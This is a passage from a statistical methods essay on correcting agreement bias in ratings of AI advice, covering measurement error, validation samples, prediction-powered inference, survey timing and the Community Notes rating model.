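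The analyst can repair both faults by replacing each label with the average true prior behind it. In the tram city, "for" becomes +0.85 and "against" becomes −0.14. But PPV and NPV have to come from the same raters, or from others with the same split of opinion.

### Error that is related to the rating

*Differential error* is error in the measured prior that is related to the rating itself. The donation experiment in the previous section, where many people gave exactly the sum they had named earlier, suggests how it could arise. Raters who want to match what they said will respond to the noise in their stated prior as well as to the belief behind it. If k is the strength of that response, the rating becomes

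R = q + b·s·p + k·s·u + noise

and the estimated slope is r·b + (1 − r)·k. Classical error is the case where k is zero. With a reliability of 0.5, the tram correction gives these results:

| k | Estimated slope | Corrected gap (true gap 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A negative k would describe raters who try to look fair by rating the side they did not tick more generously. The analyst can't distinguish these rows using only the measured priors and ratings, and therefore can't tell whether the correction went too far or not far enough.

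False reports can also distort results in medicine. *Writing a discussion section* gives the example of lung cancer patients who falsely report symptoms of depression, perhaps to express a need for care. These false reports could make depression look more closely linked to cancer than it is.

Even a highly accurate classifier can bias a regression that uses its labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined 448,000 news-site comments labelled for toxicity by both people and Perspective, a commercial classifier. Perspective agreed with the human labels 92 percent of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. Even so, they found a small negative link between toxicity and likes when they used Perspective's labels in a regression, but not when they used the human labels. A stance classifier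 could cause the same problem if, for instance, it mistook blunt writing for opposition to the tram and blunt writers also rated pro-tram memos harshly.

Keogh and White warn that analysts can accidentally create differential error by cutting a noisy continuous measure into categories, even if the original error was nondifferential. Among the tram's supporters, the lukewarm ones are most likely to end up in the "against" group, and they would have rated the memos differently from firm supporters anyway. The formula for two-way labels therefore applies only roughly to priors that vary in strength, so it is better to keep the strength wherever a design records it. *Reflection on modern methods five myths about measurement error* (2020) advises caution in claiming the size or even the direction of a bias without a formal correction or bias analysis.

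### Repairs that use a second measure

If the error is classical and r is known, dividing the estimated slope by r recovers b. *Regression calibration* gets to the same place by replacing each measured prior with the best guess at the true one:

calibrated prior = mean + r·(measured prior − mean)

If the mean is +0.5 and the reliability is 0.5, a recorded +1 becomes +0.75 and a recorded −0.5 becomes 0. The remaining error is Berkson error, so the slope is correct.

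Measuring some raters twice can provide an estimate of the reliability, r. Keogh and White regress the second measurement on the first and use the slope to estimate r. The final result should include the uncertainty in this estimate. If the uncorrected slope is 0.4 and r could be from 0.45 to 0.55, then the corrected slope, b, could be from 0.73 to 0.89. The calibration model must also include the other variables in the main regression. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the two measures should have a linear relationship with an even scatter around it.

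Measuring a prior twice doesn't detect errors that occur both times. If a rater misunderstands the question in the same way each time, the two answers agree and the measure looks more reliable than it is. Suppose the true reliability is 0.5 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.3. The regression then estimates the reliability as 0.65, the repaired b is 0.62 and the tram gap is 0.82. This correlation can't be estimated from the repeated answers, so Keogh and White recommend trying a range of plausible values.

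Differential error is more dangerous because calibration can make the estimate worse. In the row of the table above where k is 1.2, dividing the slope of 1.0 by 0.5 gives a slope of 2.0 and a gap of 2.2, much further from the truth than the uncorrected gap of 1.2. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* reports a similar result with real data, using waist measurements as a stand-in for fat around the organs. The true association with insulin resistance was 27 percent. The uncorrected waist measurements gave 30 percent, and standard regression calibration gave 67 percent. Classical error in a single predictor would have made the uncorrected figure too small, so the overestimate suggested that the error was not classical. Waist size is probably related to insulin resistance in ways that fat around the organs doesn't account for.

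Another repair uses two measures as instruments for each other. The analyst estimates the slope from only the variation that both measures share:

slope = cov(rating, second measure) / cov(first measure, second measure)

with both covariances taken within each memo and the sign adjusted for its side. If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the rating, the numerator is b·var(p) and the denominator is var(p), so the result is b without anyone having to know r. The analyst can swap the two measures and average the answers. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques for handling measurement error in experiments in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, and applied them to repeated surveys of students at Caltech. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for the error.

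Errors that the two measures share bias this method exactly as they bias calibration, so an answer from an earlier session and an estimate from past votes are a better pair than two answers to the same question. A calibrated prediction from past votes can serve as the instrument for a noisy answer, but the answer shouldn't serve as the instrument for the prediction. The formula would then divide by the variance of the predictions, which is smaller than the variance of the priors. If the predictions capture a quarter of the variance in priors, the result is four times the true b.

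The method also fails with two-way labels. If two independent classifiers each label 80 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents correctly, the formula gives b/0.6, or 1.33 instead of 0.8. The tram gap would still come out right, because the mean label is too small in the same proportion, but not if a classifier is better at identifying one side than the other. In *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*, Frazis and Loewenstein show how to bound the true slope and how to get a consistent estimate from instruments with a more general method.

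### Combining many cheap measures with a few trusted ones

The repairs described so far depend on assumptions about the error. With a *validation sample*, a random subset of raters whose priors are also measured by a better method, the analyst can observe the error instead. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, treats validation data as the only way to deal with errors in a language model's labels and advises researchers who can't collect any not to use the model.

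Most of the recent methods were built for outcomes, such as the share of posts that are hostile. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes the average prediction over the whole dataset and adds the average error found in the trusted subset. In each of its applications, the intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. *Design-based supervised learning*, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), builds a corrected value for every case. Applied to priors, a rater outside the validation sample keeps the predicted prior, g, and a rater inside it gets

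g + (p − g)/π

where π is the probability of being picked for the sample. With π = 0.1, a predicted prior of +0.2 and a trusted one of +0.6, the corrected value is 4.2. That is absurd as a description of one person, but each sampled rater also stands in for nine others, and the average over the panel is right. The method stays valid however biased the machine labels are, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes, provided that the sampling probability is known and above zero.

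Either method can therefore supply the mean prior, which removes the 2·b·m error, but the analyst can't estimate b by putting the corrected values straight into the regression. Chew and Williams (2026) state in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that the equation being solved must be linear in the mismeasured variable. A regression's equation is linear in the outcome, but it squares the predictors, and squaring corrected values like 4.2 greatly inflates their variance. With a tenth of raters in the validation sample and the predictions from the earlier example, the estimated slope would be about 13 percent of b. Design-based supervised learning can still work for predictors if the analyst corrects the squares and products in the regression formula as well as the priors. *LLMs for Social Science*, a lecture on these tools, also mentions the extension to predictors.

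The most direct method for priors is the one that Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. Their estimator, called predict-then-debias, runs the same regression three times:

estimate = cheap slope outside the sample + (trusted slope in the sample − cheap slope in the sample)

Suppose 2,000 people rate the tram memos. We have rough priors for all of them and trusted priors for 400 chosen at random. The rough priors give a slope of 0.45 among the other 1,600 and 0.48 among the 400, while the trusted priors give 0.85 among the 400. Adding the difference among the 400 to the slope among the 1,600 gives an estimate of 0.45 + (0.85 − 0.48) = 0.82. The corrected gap can be calculated the same way. This method needs no assumption about whether the error is classical, Berkson or differential, because the error has the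 same effect inside and outside a random sample.

Kluger and colleagues tested this on house prices, estimating two of the predictors, night-time light and road density, from satellite images. Each sample had 40,000 places, of which 1,500 had accurate measurements of every variable. The uncorrected regression consistently overestimated the effect of night-time light, so here too machine error did not shrink the slope. Estimates from the 1,500 accurate cases alone were right on average but varied so much that they were sometimes worse than those from the uncorrected regression. Predict-then-debias was nearly unbiased and less variable. By contrast, a later version of prediction-powered inference can lose its guarantee when the predictors are machine-made, because the function it minimises may no longer have a single lowest point.

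In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, multiple imputation and their own maximum likelihood adjustment also coped with both random and systematic errors in a predictor. Multiple imputation fills in each missing true value several times from a statistical model, while the maximum likelihood adjustment models the errors explicitly. Both rely on getting a model right, however, and Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which multiple imputation's 95 percent intervals contained the truth less than 80 percent of the time.

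*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that a validation sample of 5 to 10 percent of the texts is typically enough. For a panel of 1,000 raters, that would be 50 to 100 people, which looks too few because two common correction methods can be unstable with samples that small. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets and found both unstable below 200 expert labels. Above 200, design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the right answer, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. They tested only errors in outcomes, so the threshold is a rough guide for priors.

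Estimating the slope b takes a larger sample than estimating the panel's mean prior. With the spreads assumed earlier, estimating the mean from 200 trusted priors adds only about 0.07 to the standard error of the tram gap, while estimating b from the same 200 people would add about 0.18. Good predictions reduce both figures, but the model that makes them must not be trained on data from the same raters. If it is, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals come out too narrow.

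Even the better measure of a prior contains noise, because no expert can settle what a rater believed last week, as one could settle whether a comment is toxic. Chew and Williams handle noisy human labels by having an adjudicator review a random sample of them. In their experiments, this cut the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. They define the truth as whatever the adjudicator would decide. For priors, the equivalent truth would be whatever the better method would record, and any classical error in that method shrinks b as before.

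If the better method is direct elicitation, it also brings back reactivity. Developers could ask a few hundred randomly chosen raters for their priors just before the rating and then discard those raters' scores. If the raters answer honestly, this would give a reliable mean prior for the whole panel, but not a reliable estimate of b, which requires a trusted prior and an undisturbed rating from the same person.

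## Asking in a separate session, or after the rating

The simplest way to keep a question about raters' priors from affecting their scores is to ask it outside the rating session. Raters can answer it days or weeks earlier, before they know that any memo exists, or after they submit their scores.

### A survey with no visible link to the rating

For the tram memos, researchers might send their raters a survey with twenty questions about the city, including one about the tram line. A week or two later, they would invite the same people to rate AI advice, using a different title and not mentioning the survey, and then match the two sets of answers by worker ID. The other questions are there mainly to hide the one about the tram, but they can also supply priors for memos on other topics. A developer with regular raters could put the questions at the end of a rating session, as long as they concern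 advice that the raters won't see until a later session.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used this design with people who check AI output. They first asked 3,187 US residents on Prolific six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they invited the same people to a "seemingly unrelated" task, checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers thought participants were unlikely to remember the survey well, because the median participant had already completed 523 tasks on the platform.

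Attitudes to AI measured a week before the task still predicted performance, and did so better than demographic traits. Participants who liked AI more missed more of its errors. However, these were attitudes to the source of the advice, whereas a prior is a view on the question the advice addresses. The task also had right answers, unlike rating a memo about trams.

### A week before or a minute before

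Political scientists have tested whether it matters when they measure a moderator, a trait that changes how strongly people respond to a message. For example, racial resentment might change how people respond to a racially coded appeal. The difference in response between people who are high and low in the trait corresponds closely to the agreement effect, b. D'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025), in *Where to place sensitive questions?*, found 19 articles in leading journals that combined experiments with measures of racial prejudice. Researchers measured prejudice after the treatment in seven of them, just before it in five, and in a separate wave of the survey, often weeks apart, in the other seven.

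In *No Evidence that Measuring Moderators Alters Treatment Effects*, Sheagley and Clifford (2025) compared measuring commonly used moderators immediately before the treatment with measuring them in an earlier wave. According to d'Urso and colleagues, the timing made no difference to the moderation in nearly all cases, with racial resentment the exception. According to a social media post collected by Altmetric, there were six replications of earlier findings, four of them successful. The other two are less informative about timing, because a moderating effect that doesn't exist can't be distorted much.

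The near-match is evidence about both drift and reactivity. If asking just before had made people respond more in line with their attitudes, or if the older answers had lost much of their accuracy, moderation would have been clearly weaker using the earlier wave's answers. Drift and reactivity could cancel out only if asking just before made people respond *less* in line with their attitudes.

D'Urso and colleagues focused on sensitive questions, where they expected more problems. They analysed five experiments from four studies, all comparing asking before the treatment with asking after it. Three of the five also had a group who answered in a separate wave, generally a week earlier. The timing didn't significantly change the average prejudice people reported or their average answers on the outcome, and the effect of the treatment mostly stayed the same.

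The results were less consistent when the researchers split respondents by their level of prejudice, which is the comparison that matters for b. In one experiment, 590 white Americans chose which of two immigrants should receive a green card. Among those with high resentment of Muslim Americans, people who had answered the resentment questions a week earlier chose Christian applicants about 9 percentage points more often, and Jewish applicants 11 points less often, than people who had answered them just before choosing. Only 213 people completed both waves, and with so many comparisons some would differ by chance. D'Urso and colleagues call these effects inconsistent and say they rarely changed an experiment's conclusion.

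Comparing answers from an earlier wave with answers given just before the treatment can't reveal an effect that both timings share. Detecting one requires a group that answers no questions before the treatment. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026) included such a group in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*. Their other participants first answered one of two versions of a racial resentment battery or a set of questions asking directly whether they endorsed racial stereotypes. They found no widespread bias, but they did find some with the stereotype questions. They had expected less subtle questions to be riskier, because these could bring racial attitudes to mind even in the control group and so hide the treatment's effect.

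A stance question about trams bluntly names the memo's topic, but few people would find it embarrassing. Racial attitudes are also older and more settled than most people's views on a tram line, so a question is less likely to create them and a week is less likely to change them. The survey evidence suggests that large distortions from either timing are unlikely, but it comes from attitudes that should be unusually stable.

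### What an old answer is worth

An earlier answer contains the usual random noise, and the opinion behind it may have moved since. Call the correlation between raters' true priors on the day of the survey and on the day of the rating the stability. If the spread of opinion stays the same and the noise is classical, a regression of the ratings on the old answers gives

estimated slope = b × reliability × stability

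Noise inflates the variance of the old answers, as in the previous section, and drift weakens their connection with the opinion that affected the rating. With a reliability of 0.8 and a stability of 0.9, the slope is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the tram example, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.58, and the corrected gap between the memos is 0.78 instead of 1.0.

Researchers can estimate the 0.72 directly by asking the same question twice in a random group that won't rate anything, with the same interval as between the survey and the rating. If the two answers are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them also equals reliability times stability. Dividing the slope by that correlation recovers b, so researchers don't need to know how much of the loss came from noise and how much from drift.

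The percentages of people who changed their answers in the experiments by Clifford et al. and Jordan et al. are a poor substitute, because respondents answered twice within a single survey. Many also read new information in between, so part of the change was a real response to that information.

Such a percentage also means different things on different scales. On a for-or-against question with opinion evenly split, if 30 percent of people switch sides, the correlation between their first and second answers is only 0.4. On a five-point scale with answers spread evenly, if 30 percent move by one point, the correlation is still about 0.93. In both cases 70 percent of people gave the same answer, but the reliability is not 0.7.

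A separate survey has room for more than one question about the tram, and averaging several answers reduces the noise. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four equally good ones with unrelated errors has a reliability of

4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

The experiments on timing mostly used sets of questions like this; one measure of sexism in d'Urso and colleagues' data had 14. The stability they found may therefore overstate how stable answers to a single question would be. But four questions on trams would be harder to hide among the others, so it may be better to spread them over two surveys.

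Drift can also shift the whole panel's priors. Suppose news of a cost overrun lowers the raters' mean prior from +0.6 at the survey to +0.5 at the rating. An analyst who has the right slope but uses the old mean gets a gap of 1.16. A short survey of other people from the same population on the day of the rating would supply the new mean without asking the raters anything.

### Raters who don't return and questions that linger

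Many people who take the survey never do the rating. In the green card experiment, 303 people answered the first wave and 213 came back a week later, a loss of about 30 percent. In Beck and colleagues' study, 1,230 of the 3,187 survey respondents (39 percent) completed the second task. To end up with 400 raters whose priors are known, researchers would need to survey about 570 people at the first return rate and about 1,040 at the second. Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 per survey response, or £1.94 for each person who returned, almost the same as the £1.95 they paid for the second task.

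Dropout biases the correction if the people who return differ from the others in how strongly they react to agreement, and the analyst applies the returners' b to everyone else. The people who return may, for example, care most about local politics and mark down an opposing memo most severely. Losing more supporters than opponents doesn't by itself bias the correction, because the analyst knows the returners' priors and adjusts their ratings for them.

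Beck and colleagues' data show how hard such differences are to interpret. They filled the empty places with 1,554 people who had never taken the survey. The newcomers performed much like the survey respondents who were relatively favourable to AI, the group that missed more errors. Perhaps people who answer surveys and then return are more sceptical or more careful, or perhaps a survey about AI made its respondents warier a week later. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

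The second possibility is an example of panel conditioning, in which taking part in an earlier round of a study changes people. After a survey about the tram, a rater might start to notice news about it, or form an opinion for the first time. The opinion would be real and the correction would handle it, but the panel would then differ from raters who took no survey. A week may also be too short for simpler effects to fade. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that some priming effects, in which one question or message changes how people respond to a later one, can last for weeks.

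Two of the experiments that d'Urso and colleagues analysed give an ambiguous hint of this. In both, people read messages about health care or welfare that referred to race openly or in coded terms. Among people with little racial prejudice, those who answered the prejudice questions a week before the messages supported the health policies less than those who answered afterwards, though only for one type of message in each experiment. The early questions might have had a lasting effect, but the messages could also have altered some of the late answers and so changed who counted as having little prejudice.

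### Choosing judges for their beliefs about COVID-19

Some research on AI oversight has already used an early survey of beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had human judges interact with AI systems and then decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides. In the others, called consultancy, a single AI argued for an assigned side, which was right half the time.

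To find judges with known beliefs, the researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific about the origin of the virus, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and masks. They shortlisted 158 and kept 68. Half of those kept held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The survey cost $1,973, or about $29 for each judge they kept. They used Prolific IDs to link the survey answers to the later sessions, and a language model picked claims related to the questions each judge had answered.

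The early survey asked about general beliefs in a separate session, but every session after it began with direct elicitation. The judge read the claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before hearing from the AI. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancy sessions, and the 51 who went on to the debates averaged 8.8 more, so they had plenty of practice at committing to a verdict before hearing the arguments. Keeping the survey separate from the task couldn't prevent reactivity to that opening verdict.

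The consultancy results illustrate the difficulty. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's opening verdict. Those figures imply that judges finished on the consultant's side in 86 percent of sessions when the consultant had argued for their opening verdict and in 60 percent when the consultant had argued against it. The 26-point difference may come from what the judges already believed, from a wish to stand by the verdict they had just marked, or from both. Not asking for an opening verdict in a random half of the sessions would have helped to tell these apart.

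The early survey alone couldn't have replaced the opening verdicts, because broad beliefs seem to have been a weak guide to judges' verdicts on particular claims. Before the debates, mainstream judges got 64.2 percent of the claims right and sceptics 62.0 percent; before the consultancy sessions, the figures were 63.4 and 59.3 percent. Accuracy tests this only indirectly, since a true claim may fit either group's beliefs. But a broad belief could still leave a narrow question open. For example, someone who believes in masks could reasonably accept or reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

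An early survey for policy advice should therefore ask about the actual decision, such as whether to build this tram line, and not just about public transport or the size of government. Developers therefore need to know the topics before they send out the survey. Choosing only people with firm views, as Rahman and colleagues did, makes the agreement effect easier to detect but provides no data on raters in the middle. The estimate of b applies to those raters only if the effect increases linearly with the strength of the prior.

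### Asking after the rating

A question asked after the rating can't change the score. But if the memo has changed the rater's mind, the answer is no longer a prior, and treating it as a prior causes *post-treatment bias*.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres) illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of a civics class. Researchers want to know whether the class makes students more likely to vote, and they adjust for interest in politics, measured after the class. The class raises interest among students who were open to it, so those who took it and still have low interest are an unusually disengaged group, mostly from poorer families. The low-interest students who didn't take the class include many whose interest it would have raised. When the researchers compare the two low-interest groups, the class may appear to reduce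 voting even if it doesn't.

The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. Adjusting for, or selecting on, something measured after the treatment is also common. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they examined from three leading political science journals. In nine, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

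In the tram example, the bias can arise even if a memo moves all its readers equally. Suppose the memo for the line shifts every reader 0.1 towards its side, and the better memo, against the line, shifts every reader 0.3 towards its side. The slope is still correct because everyone who read the same memo moved by the same amount. But the mean reported prior across the two groups falls from +0.5 to +0.4, and the corrected gap becomes 0.84, which understates the better memo's lead because that memo persuaded its readers.

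More serious trouble arises when the raters who move are the ones who liked the memo. Let n be the part of a rating that neither quality nor the prior explains, and let c be the shift towards the memo's side that goes with each extra point of n. The estimated slope becomes

(b·var(p) + c·var(n)) / (var(p) + c²·var(n))

Take the spreads from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the priors and 1.5 for n:

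| c | Estimated slope when b = 0.8 | Corrected gap (true gap 1.0) | Estimated slope when b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.59 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

With a c of 0.1, a rater who scores the memo a full point higher than expected shifts their stated position by only a twentieth of the scale from −1 to +1. Yet this raises the estimated agreement effect by two thirds, and it would produce an estimated effect of 0.59 even if agreement had no influence on ratings. A negative c would describe raters who praise an opposing memo and then restate their own position more firmly to show that they haven't given in.

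Experiments have found little sign that a treatment changes people's later answers about racial attitudes. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, asked 1,590 people whether the government spends too much on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". They randomly placed four questions about racial resentment before or after this one. Measured resentment was about 2 percent lower among people who answered the resentment questions after the "assistance" wording, and about 7 percent lower after the "welfare" wording, than among people who answered them first. Neither difference was statistically significant. The wording's effect on answers about spending was about 15 percent smaller among people who answered the resentment questions afterwards, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. D'Urso and colleagues also found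 no significant change in average prejudice when the questions came after the treatment.

These tests offer limited reassurance, because they mostly compare averages. In the table above, the mean reported prior is +0.5 in every row, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem in any of them. It is more informative to test how strongly the attitude predicts the outcome, and that evidence is more mixed. Albertson and Jessee report suggestive signs that resentment was a weaker predictor of views on spending when they measured it afterwards. In the green card experiment, people with high resentment of Muslim Americans avoided Muslim applicants less when the resentment questions came last. The difference was about 11 percentage points compared with asking just before and 9 points compared with asking a week earlier. If anything, asking afterwards seems to have weakened the link in these surveys.

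Asking after a rating of advice may well have a different effect. One word in a question about spending is unlikely to change anyone's racial attitudes, but a memo against the tram is written to change people's minds about it. Like Naveed and Fain's participants, many of Rahman and colleagues' judges changed their minds, reversing their verdicts in 24 to 38 percent of sessions, depending on the format and the judges' beliefs.

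Researchers could instead ask raters what they had thought before reading the memo. The answers would probably reflect much of the raters' new opinion, since many of Jordan and colleagues' respondents didn't notice that their answers had changed within a few minutes. Researchers can safely leave questions about things a memo can't change, such as a rater's age or district, until the end, but these measure the prior only indirectly.

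### AI judges and fresh contexts

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. A model has no access to earlier conversations unless the software provides it. A developer can therefore ask for the model's view on the tram in one conversation and have it rate the memos in new ones. Each new conversation is a *fresh context*, which works like a separate session but requires no delay. If both requests were in the same conversation, the model would generate its rating from text that included its stated view, which could directly affect the score.

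If the model's version is fixed, its opinions don't drift between the two conversations, and no judge drops out. The developer can also repeat the question as often as needed. If the model answers "for" or "against" 100 times, the standard error of its average position, on the scale from −1 to +1, is at most 0.1. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording, so the developer should vary the wording too. When asking about the model's prior, the developer also has to include any instructions the model receives when it rates, such as a role to play, because they may change the answer.

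Experiments with AI judges by Rahman and colleagues show why those instructions matter. They reran the human judges' sessions with GPT-4o as the judge, either without a persona or with one that stated a participant's demographic traits and beliefs about COVID-19. In the consultancy sessions, the persona raised the model's agreement with the human verdicts from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. In the debates, it made little difference (67.9 percent without a persona and 66.1 percent with one). Beliefs written into the instructions can change a model's judgments, at least when it sees arguments for only one side. But a persona assigns a prior, and the results don't show what the model would have favoured without one.

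The correction used so far relies on priors that vary between raters, but repeated ratings by one model on one question all share a single prior, so even an exact measure of that prior isn't enough. The developer has to use many questions instead, with a memo for each side of each question. The gap between the two scores is again the difference in quality plus 2b times the prior, so regressing the gaps on the model's priors gives a slope of 2b. This works only if the model's prior is unrelated to which side has the better memo. A well-informed model may lean towards the side with the stronger arguments, and those arguments may also make that side's memos better. The estimate of b would then be too large, and the correction would penalise good advice because the model was already right about the question.

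## Inferring priors from past votes

An analyst can estimate a rater's priors from their past votes. If someone has rated thirty memos on city spending and usually preferred the ones in favour of public transport, the analyst can make a fair guess at their view of the tram line. This requires no extra question, so it can't affect the next rating. But votes are only indirect evidence of belief, and some of the resulting errors don't shrink with more votes.

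The best-documented system of this kind is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so its algorithm has to infer from the ratings who usually disagrees with whom. X also releases the ratings and the code, so outside researchers have been able to test the method in detail.

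### The Community Notes model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind the program, which had that name at the time. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the model predicts each rating as

rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater leaning × note leaning)

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score every note high. The rater's and the note's leanings can each be positive or negative, so their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. With an overall mean of 0.5, a leniency of 0.1, a quality of 0.1 and a note leaning of +0.5, the model predicts a rating of 0.9 from a rater with a leaning of +0.4 and 0.5 from a rater with a leaning of −0.4.

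This is almost the tram equation, with the rater's leaning in place of the prior, p, and the note's leaning in place of b·s. X decides whether to publish a note mainly from its estimated quality after subtracting the agreement term, so Community Notes already corrects for something like priors without asking raters for them.

Unlike the analyst in the tram city, the algorithm has no advance information about which side a note is on. The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary leanings and adjusts all the numbers step by step to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. People who like the same notes end up with similar leanings. Political scientists have long used *ideal-point* models in much the same way, to place legislators on a scale based on their votes on bills. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports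 that a single dimension explains over 83 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

The scale and sign of the leanings are arbitrary. Doubling every rater's leaning and halving every note's leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does reversing all the signs. This doesn't matter for a correction, because an analyst who knows which memos favour the tram can set the sign, and a regression slope adjusts to the scale.

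The fitting procedure also penalizes large values, because many raters give too few ratings for a reliable estimate of their leaning. In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, the median rater gave only 8. By March 2025 the median had risen to 29, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, but more than a quarter of raters still had fewer than 10. To calculate the penalty, X multiplies the square of each leaning by 0.03 and the square of each leniency and quality by 0.15. It also leaves out raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than 5.

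### Raters with few votes

Suppose each rater in the tram city has already scored some one-sided transport memos of known quality. The agreement effect is 0.8, as before, the priors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and everything else that affects a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The obvious estimate of a rater's prior is the average amount by which their scores favoured the pro-transport side, divided by 0.8. After ten memos, this estimate has a reliability of only 0.51, so about half of its variance is due to chance.

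A penalty on leanings multiplies the estimate by

n × 0.8² / (n × 0.8² + penalty)

where n is the number of memos. If the penalty equals the variance of the chance part of a score divided by the variance of the priors (2.25 / 0.36 = 6.25), this multiplier equals the reliability. The shrunken estimate then behaves like a prediction, with Berkson error, and a regression on it gives the right b. The table uses this penalty and the usual tram panel, whose mean prior is +0.5.

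| Earlier votes per rater | Estimate when the votes alone suggest +1 | Corrected gap (true gap 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.34 | 0.47 |
| 10 | +0.51 | 0.60 |
| 50 | +0.84 | 0.87 |
| 200 | +0.95 | 0.96 |

The gap is too small even though b is right, because the penalty pulls every rater's estimate toward zero and these raters aren't neutral on average. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty amounts to assuming that leanings follow a bell curve centred on zero, so a new rater is treated as neutral until the votes indicate otherwise. Pulling the estimates for raters with few votes toward the panel's mean of +0.5 would correct the gap, but the analyst would have to know that mean first.

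X's penalties aren't necessarily the ideal size for estimating raters' leanings. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on quality large to avoid publishing bad notes, not to get calibrated estimates. An analyst who borrows the method should therefore check its output against a validation sample before treating it as predictions.

The pull toward zero is visible in X's data. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to about 213 million ratings by 1.07 million raters. Across all raters, the leanings form a single peak around zero. Among the roughly 600,000 with at least 50 ratings, they instead form two separate camps on the main dimension, so many of the apparent moderates probably just haven't rated much.

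Goyal and colleagues give a rough idea of how many past votes are needed. They split each rater's votes into random halves and used each half to estimate how strongly the rater responds to a note's quality. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.33 among people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 among those with at least 500. The numbers may differ for a rater's leaning, which the test didn't measure, but they suggest that a few dozen votes can be a weak basis for describing a person.

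### The missing zero point

Suppose a panel gives high scores to every memo in favour of public transport and low scores to every memo against it. The panel may favour public transport, or the memos in favour may be better. More ratings from the same people can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same scores.

The model shows this exactly. Add some number c to every rater's leaning, and subtract c × (note leaning) from every note's quality. The quality and agreement terms together become

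quality − c × (note leaning) + (rater leaning + c) × (note leaning)

The two terms with c cancel, so every predicted rating stays the same, but the order of the notes by quality may change. For example, if one note has a leaning of +1 and a quality of 0.4, and another has a leaning of −1 and a quality of 0.5, then setting c to −0.1 changes their qualities to 0.5 and 0.4, which reverses their order. A rater at +0.3 moves to +0.2. Leaving out leniency and the overall mean, that rater's predicted scores for the two notes are 0.7 and 0.2 both before and after the change.

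Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that this problem is general. If ratings follow the model, for any two notes with different leanings there is a shift that reverses their order without changing any rating. So no method that uses only ratings can guarantee the right order, however many ratings it has. Such a shift can't reverse the order of notes with the same leaning, because it changes their qualities equally.

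The algorithm still produces one answer because the penalties favour some solutions over others. The penalty on rater leanings is smallest when they average zero, which pulls the zero point toward the average rater. Gamba and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the zero point lies between true neutrality and the average rater. In their simulations with equal penalties, it moved about halfway when the raters' mean leaning was small. With the same shift in the tram city, the algorithm would estimate a mean prior of +0.5 as +0.25, and the corrected gap would be 0.6. Treating the average rater as neutral would leave the raw gap of 0.2.

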